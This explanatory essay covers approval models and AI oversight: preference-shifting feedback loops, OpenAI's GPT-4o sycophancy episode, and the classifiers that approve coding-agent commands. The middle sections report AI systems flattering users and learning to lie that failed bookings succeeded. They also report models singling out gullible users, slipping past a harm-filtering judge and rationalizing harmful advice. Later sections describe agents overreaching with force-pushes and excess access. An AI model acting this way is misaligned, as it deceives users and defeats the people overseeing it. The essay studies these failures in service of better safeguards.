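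Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles when outcomes respond only mildly to the model and the measure of error has a suitable shape. Otherwise it may never settle. A stable forecast is still a problem for the council because it passes every test of accuracy. Comparing 62.5% with the residents' actual votes would not reveal that the forecast itself had added 2.5 points to approval. If residents were more easily swayed, so that approval rose by half a point for each point of forecast, the forecast would settle at 70%.

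In some cases, developers can use a few successive rounds of retraining to calculate what people would have thought without the forecast, as Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In the bus example, the forecasts are 60%, 62% and 62.4%. The second increase (0.4 points) is a fifth of the first (2 points), so the strength of the influence is 0.2. The first forecast was 10 points above an even split, so it added 0.2 × 10 = 2 points to the second forecast. Subtracting those 2 points from 62% gives an uninfluenced approval of 60%.

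Hardt also considers influence so strong that raising a forecast by one point raises approval by more than one point. Ordinary retraining would then push the forecasts ever further from the middle. If developers add a large enough penalty for extreme forecasts, retraining settles on a scaled version of the opinion people hold independently of the model.

Scaling does no harm if the influence is equally strong for every plan, because the plans stay in the same order. But suppose that without a forecast, plan A would have 60% approval and plan B would have 58%, and that the forecast influences residents more strongly for B (0.5) than for A (0.2). Without a penalty, retraining settles at 62.5% for A and 66% for B, so the less popular plan comes out ahead. Developers could still measure the influence for each plan separately and correct for it. If residents' opinions or responsiveness changed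 between rounds, the calculation would need further assumptions.

Hardt's approach assumes that part of what people think does not depend on the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a loop in which that part can change too. The model's outputs change users' preferences, users keep the outputs they now prefer, and developers train the next model on those outputs. Correcting for the effect of last week's forecast does not show what residents would have wanted after several years without the system.

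### When the system changes what people want

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose judgment a system should follow if it can change that judgment. In their notation, θ is a person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ is how a person in that state rates the system's actions. Those actions can change θ, so a person may find an action terrible today and welcome it next month.

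In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, and doesn't want it to happen even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would want to see such material always, even if he later lost interest in it. The first exposure gets a rating of −100 from the original Bob, and each further exposure gets +100 from the Bob it has created. A system that adds up his ratings as they come in has a total of

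−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

after three steps, so converting him pays off.

An approval model trained on Bob's original judgment and then frozen would reject the first exposure. But Carroll and colleagues show that freezing is not always safe. If developers collected the data after Bob had become a conspiracy theorist, a planner using the frozen model would keep him that way, and would try to convert him again if he recovered by chance. Retraining might not help either, because Bob would give the same answers as before if he were still a conspiracy theorist.

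A frozen model can also lead a planner to change people's preferences away from the ones the model learned, as a side effect of giving them what they wanted. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that follows his present wishes will encourage him to become one, but he will hate the life once he has it. If the assistant still consults its frozen model of him, it will keep encouraging him to write poetry while he is miserable.

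Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgment counts, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | The system can keep people as they were, or leave them unhappy with the result |
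| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system cannot help people improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, still pay |
| One version of the person, chosen by the designers | The designers have to decide which version is right |
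| Every version, each of which must like the result at least as much as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

The last rule is the most cautious about relying on what people will approve of later. In the bus city example, it would allow shade at the stops, which residents like now and will keep liking. It would reject a plan to replace parking with a bus lane if residents hate the idea today but would love the lane after using it for two years. The rule avoids manipulation, but it also blocks many changes that people would later be glad of.

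Mathematics alone can't determine which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues note that the influence on Bob can seem desirable if the same numbers are given a different story. In the bus city, drivers might come to prefer the bus because they tried it and found it faster, or because the city wore them down with advertising. An approval model could record the same rise in approval in both cases. Someone has to decide which kind of persuasion is acceptable, and that decision belongs among the goals people set.

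### Flattery in ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

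OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

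A small calculation shows how a signal that helps at a low weight can do harm at a higher one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total reward that comes from user ratings, the honest answer earns

0.8 − 0.2w

and the flattering answer earns

0.6 + 0.3w

The honest answer wins until w reaches 0.4, and beyond that point training favors flattery. Neither signal has changed.

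OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt "slightly off". Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI decided to trust them over the experts. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the company was checking the model with the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. A city would make the same mistake if it trained a planner on an approval model and then used that model's scores as proof that the planner was good.

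Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over behavior problems, even when user ratings look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions before release.

An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. The analysis by Carroll and colleagues suggests that this would solve only part of the problem. A system that looks further ahead can learn that flattery eventually reduces users' trust, just as clickbait reduces viewers' trust in a video site. But it also has more time to change what satisfies people. Carroll and colleagues study a simple model in which a person can change permanently from one state to another. They prove that a system maximizing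 the person's ratings over a long enough period will cause the change if it can then keep the person more satisfied on average than it could without the change.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still finds the ratings useful and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Complaints may therefore be safer evidence than praise, which would fit Drexler's expectation that models will predict concern more reliably than approval.

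It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI described them as one likely cause among several, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models playing the users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, over several rounds on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

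In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model reported it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted encouragement. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this kind of training.

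Most real users would probably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated therapy users easy to manipulate. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize and mislead them while treating the others properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Similarly, a council that checked only an approval model's average accuracy could miss a planner that misleads one small neighborhood.

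The researchers then added a separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, which removed conversations it classified as harmful from the training data. This is close to using an approval model as a filter, although the judge screened training examples rather than finished answers. The filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

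The judge often failed to detect these subtler tactics. It detected most of the harm in the therapy and political conversations, but the model still learned to behave badly from borderline examples the judge let through. Ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which would make the remaining problem harder to find.

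Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues let the trained model think before it answered, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. Shah had suggested that a grader could examine a planner's reasoning, but this is less promising if training also teaches the planner to rationalize.

Users may be easier to exploit than paid raters because they reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, while a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it. This is a drawback of personalized approval models. A planner that could query a separate model of each councillor could learn to tailor its summary to each one. It would have less to exploit if it could query only one model of the whole council.

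Manipulation is easier to study in simulations than with real people, but Williams and colleagues concede that one of their simulated settings, in which users took up a harmful habit and then felt good about it, was unrealistic. They point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues that used human raters and found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people about factual and coding questions. The simulated users had no lasting opinions to change, and OpenAI's accounts describe what users liked but include no measure of how their judgment was affected. Both cases therefore give stronger evidence that models learn to exploit ratings than they do that flattery makes people worse judges.

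### From training signals to frozen models

GPT-4o and the simulated chatbots learned from approval ratings, but a planner that consults a frozen approval model may learn nothing from its scores. If the planner's parameters are also fixed, it cannot learn from a bad score to hide a failed booking or look for gullible councillors. The GPT-4o and chatbot cases are therefore direct evidence against using approval as a training reward, but only indirect evidence against consulting an approval model.

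An approval model trained on thumbs-up clicks would give flattering summaries high scores from the start, and a planner that ranked drafts by score would pick them without any further training. This is another reason to train the approval model on considered judgments instead of clicks.

Upgrading the model based on people's reactions also brings back the feedback loop that freezing it removes. The city could measure part of the model's influence by withholding the forecasts from a random group of residents. If 60% of that group approve of the bus lane and 62.5% of everyone else do, publishing the forecast has probably raised approval by about 2.5 percentage points. Developers could then train next year's model only on the group that saw no forecasts. But those residents would still ride the buses that the old model helped choose, and their opinions would change with experience. Correcting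 for that change too would discard what they had learned from using the service.

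## What happens when a model replaces human approval of coding agents' actions

The closest existing systems to Drexler's approval service are the models that now approve commands for coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, launched in March 2026, sends an agent's requests to a second model instead of the user. OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for its own coding agent, Codex. Both features are used in real work, so they show how far a model can replace human approval.

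Auto mode has quickly become the normal way to use Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview for one subscription type. In August, Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team subscribers, and in late October announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless a user or employer had chosen otherwise.

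### From a proposed command to a decision

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without review, because the user can inspect and undo the edits later. Users can also write rules that always allow or forbid particular commands. Most other actions, including commands that reach the internet or change systems other people use, go to a second model, the classifier.

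The classifier is a general-purpose Claude model with written instructions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations of those commands. Anthropic leaves the explanations out so that a persuasive one can't sway the decision. It found that the classifier caught fewer overreaching actions when it could read the explanations. Drexler's scheme needs a similar safeguard, because a planner that describes its own plans can slant the description.

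The instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data irreversibly or sending private data outside the company, along with some exceptions. They treat whatever the user asked for as authorized, but anything the agent decides on its own is unauthorized until the user approves it. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work within a software project. The agent found matching branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block this, because the deletion can't be undone and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

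When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so the command stays blocked and the agent continues with whatever else it can do.

### Mistaking one consent for another

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no check of every command it receives, then reasons more carefully about those it flags. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

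| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then careful check | 0.4% | 17% |

The careful check prevents about 810 needless blocks in every 10,000 ordinary actions, but it lets through about one in ten of the overreaching actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because constant blocking would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to remove. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

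As in the earlier filter example, the number of bad actions that get through also depends on how many the agent attempts. Suppose an agent overreaches 5 times in 10,000 actions. The classifier stops about four of these and misses one, while blocking about 40 ordinary actions. Nine in ten blocks are mistaken, but this is tolerable because the agent usually only has to retry. If an agent overreaches 50 times in 10,000 actions, the same classifier misses eight or nine.

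In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes). The agent then tries to force-push, which overwrites the shared record of earlier work, and the classifier treats the user's request as permission. In other cases, the classifier relied on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic calls such signals "approval-shaped evidence".

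Replacing the user's approval with a model's prediction is close to treating hypothetical consent as actual consent. The user might have agreed to a force-push if the agent had asked, and an accurate approval model might predict that. But the user hadn't agreed, and might have refused on learning that the force-push would erase a colleague's work.

In March, Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The rules it published later are strict about consent. For example, to permit a force-push, the user must say which branch the agent may overwrite, so "you can force-push" is not enough. Each approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing permission. If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", the agent cannot decide for itself that the review has happened and deploy.

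If a city adopted the same rules for its bus planner, permission to "simplify the number 9" would not cover closing the stop outside the dialysis clinic, because nobody mentioned the clinic. Such rules are still hard to apply to ordinary conversation. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, used tasks in which the user's authorization was deliberately ambiguous.

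### Is the classifier better than the people it replaces?

By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts and rejecting 39% of plans. A plan gives people more to object to, since they may reject it for being clumsy or incomplete, and the gap doesn't show how many commands they should have refused.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands before auto mode became the default. Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written rules to let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. Without the classifier, these users' commands would have received very little review.

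The study of 1,053 paid testers also ran the classifier on the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands and the classifier blocked 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. This is strong evidence that the classifier recognizes obvious danger better than people clicking through prompts, but weaker evidence about how it compares with careful engineers working on their own software. The planted commands also probably had little to do with what the testers had asked for, so the study provides less evidence about the harder problem of deciding what a user's request covers.

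A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% in this study. The March figure of 0.4% shows that auto mode was not blocking everything, though it comes from different actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

Testers caught fewer commands later in their sessions, which fits approval fatigue. But people who click quickly also see more prompts, so those who reached fifty prompts may have been less careful from the start. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids this problem by following the same 400 repeat reviewers of code written by AI agents across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects. Some reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents were reliable, but the drop in comments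 suggests they were also looking less closely.

In Anthropic's other comparison, which uses real work from May and June, a model graded how much harm occurred in sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Deleting rows from a live company database is one example of such harm.

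These sessions had real consequences, unlike the testers' sessions, but users chose which mode to work in. If they kept manual approval for their most dangerous work, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier were equally good reviewers. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes one user who works this way, an engineer at the technology company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session involves live infrastructure.

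The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Ten harmful sessions make up 6.3% of 160 flagged sessions but 2.4% of 416. The comparison is encouraging, but the tester study is better evidence that the classifier itself causes the difference.

### A reviewer swap

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands without asking for permission. When it needs to go outside the sandbox, Auto-review sends the request to a separate agent instead of the user. This agent considers the user's instructions, the company's security policy and the likely effects of the action.

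*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three.

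The reviewer is separate because the main agent's training pushes it to finish the task, which can lead it to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Drexler makes the same case for separating roles, although here, as in Claude Code, the same company supplies the models for both roles.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate about the limits, since the sandbox keeps the same ones and the same actions still need approval, but it understates the change in who approves them. Previously, a person approved each action outside the sandbox, even if hastily. Now the person authorizes the reviewer, and the reviewer authorizes the action. Delegating approval this way is reasonable as long as the person can overrule the reviewer.

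Codex users can overrule a refusal by selecting the blocked action and approving it for one retry. This approval doesn't cover similar actions later. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. An employer's policy also takes precedence over an employee's, so for some decisions the principal is the employer, not the person using the agent. A mistaken approval is harder to overrule, because the action has already run by the time the user notices.

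Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests in a sample that users had approved themselves. That figure measures agreement with users' clicks, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. Auto-review also refused 90.3% of constructed cases in which an agent overreached, which is more informative because a reviewer couldn't score well by approving everything. These cases were partly artificial, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's result on 52 real actions. Trębacz and colleagues say that nobody should treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

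### Predicting clicks or checking authorization

Drexler's approval model would predict what people think of an action, whereas the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex mostly check whether the user has authorized it and whether a written rule forbids it. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. A busy user might well have approved this. Auto mode blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the request called for.

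If Anthropic had trained a model on users' clicks, it would have learned to approve nearly everything. The testers approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so even a perfect predictor of their clicks would have approved the same 910. The classifier agreed with the testers on only 247 of the commands, and nearly all of its value came from the commands on which it disagreed with them.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. A third of those who answered said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approve by default. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver a project and decided not to read anything. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals are not enough to show that a user wants the system to make the same decision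 in future.

People may also lack the information to judge a request, even when they read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 incident reports, points out that prompts usually show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

Developers could collect better training data by asking people to make deliberate choices. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share. Their model predicted participants' decisions with 85.1% accuracy overall, and 94.4% on its high-confidence predictions. Accuracy was 66.9% with no record of a person's earlier decisions, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved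 this by 10.8%.

This is much closer to Drexler's approval model than either company's reviewer is, but the model still learns from people's mistaken answers. When participants wrongly thought that a task required certain data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. On average, participants attached the condition "ask me next time" to more than half of their answers. A system that treated "yes, but ask me next time" as permission for the next request would have predicted the "yes" correctly but ignored the condition.

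### Who writes the rules

Written rules are easier to change than a learned model of approval. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, who configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. A change like this needs no retraining or new judgments from users. An auditor can also read written rules much more easily than preferences that a model has learned from thousands of clicks.

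A model that follows written instructions does better on the test for an external goal than a filter trained on residents' reactions to an old policy, because a new council could change the instructions and see the effect on the next plan. But Anthropic and OpenAI write the default rules, and many users will probably never edit them, so the companies decide which risks are acceptable for those users.

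The rules also cover only part of what people want. Auto-review is meant to stop serious or irreversible harm, and it doesn't examine an agent's work inside its sandbox. A similar reviewer for an agent that plans bus service could stop it from selling a depot without permission, but would approve a timetable that leaves night-shift nurses without a ride home, because the council asked for a timetable and no rule covers the nurses.

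One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had a similar experience after giving an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed several other projects, which its permissions allowed but the user had not intended. An approval model of the kind Drexler describes could help by predicting that the user would object, even though no rule forbids the change. It could then prompt the agent to ask the user, without having the power to grant permission itself.

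### When the question comes back to a person

Returning a difficult decision to a person helps only if the person considers it carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

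For one group, a model selected which actions the participants had to approve or deny. It referred all 7 overreaching actions to them, along with 3 of the 11 that the tasks required. The participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions. Another group had to approve or deny all 18 actions, and approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Participants who were asked about fewer actions, as Drexler hopes an approval model will make possible, were not noticeably stricter.

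Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. They may have found the call helpful, and their agreement authorized it. In the group with the model, 30% let the assistant announce publicly that they were traveling, which is harder to defend. Participants had nothing to lose in the simulation, so people would probably be more careful with their own money and messages.

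Yan asked a third group to set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They later approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked less overreach than the group that reviewed every action.

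The participants had good reason to choose "ask", because they didn't know what the assistant would propose. But "ask" only postpones a decision, possibly until the person is busy. A council that told its planner to ask about every clinic stop would have the same problem. A rule such as "never move a clinic stop more than 50 meters" would settle many cases in advance and leave councillors fewer to consider at the end of a long meeting.

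Experienced users seem to supervise in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck about running several sessions in auto mode at once and checking in when needed. The engineer still reads every code review Claude drafts before it goes to a colleague.
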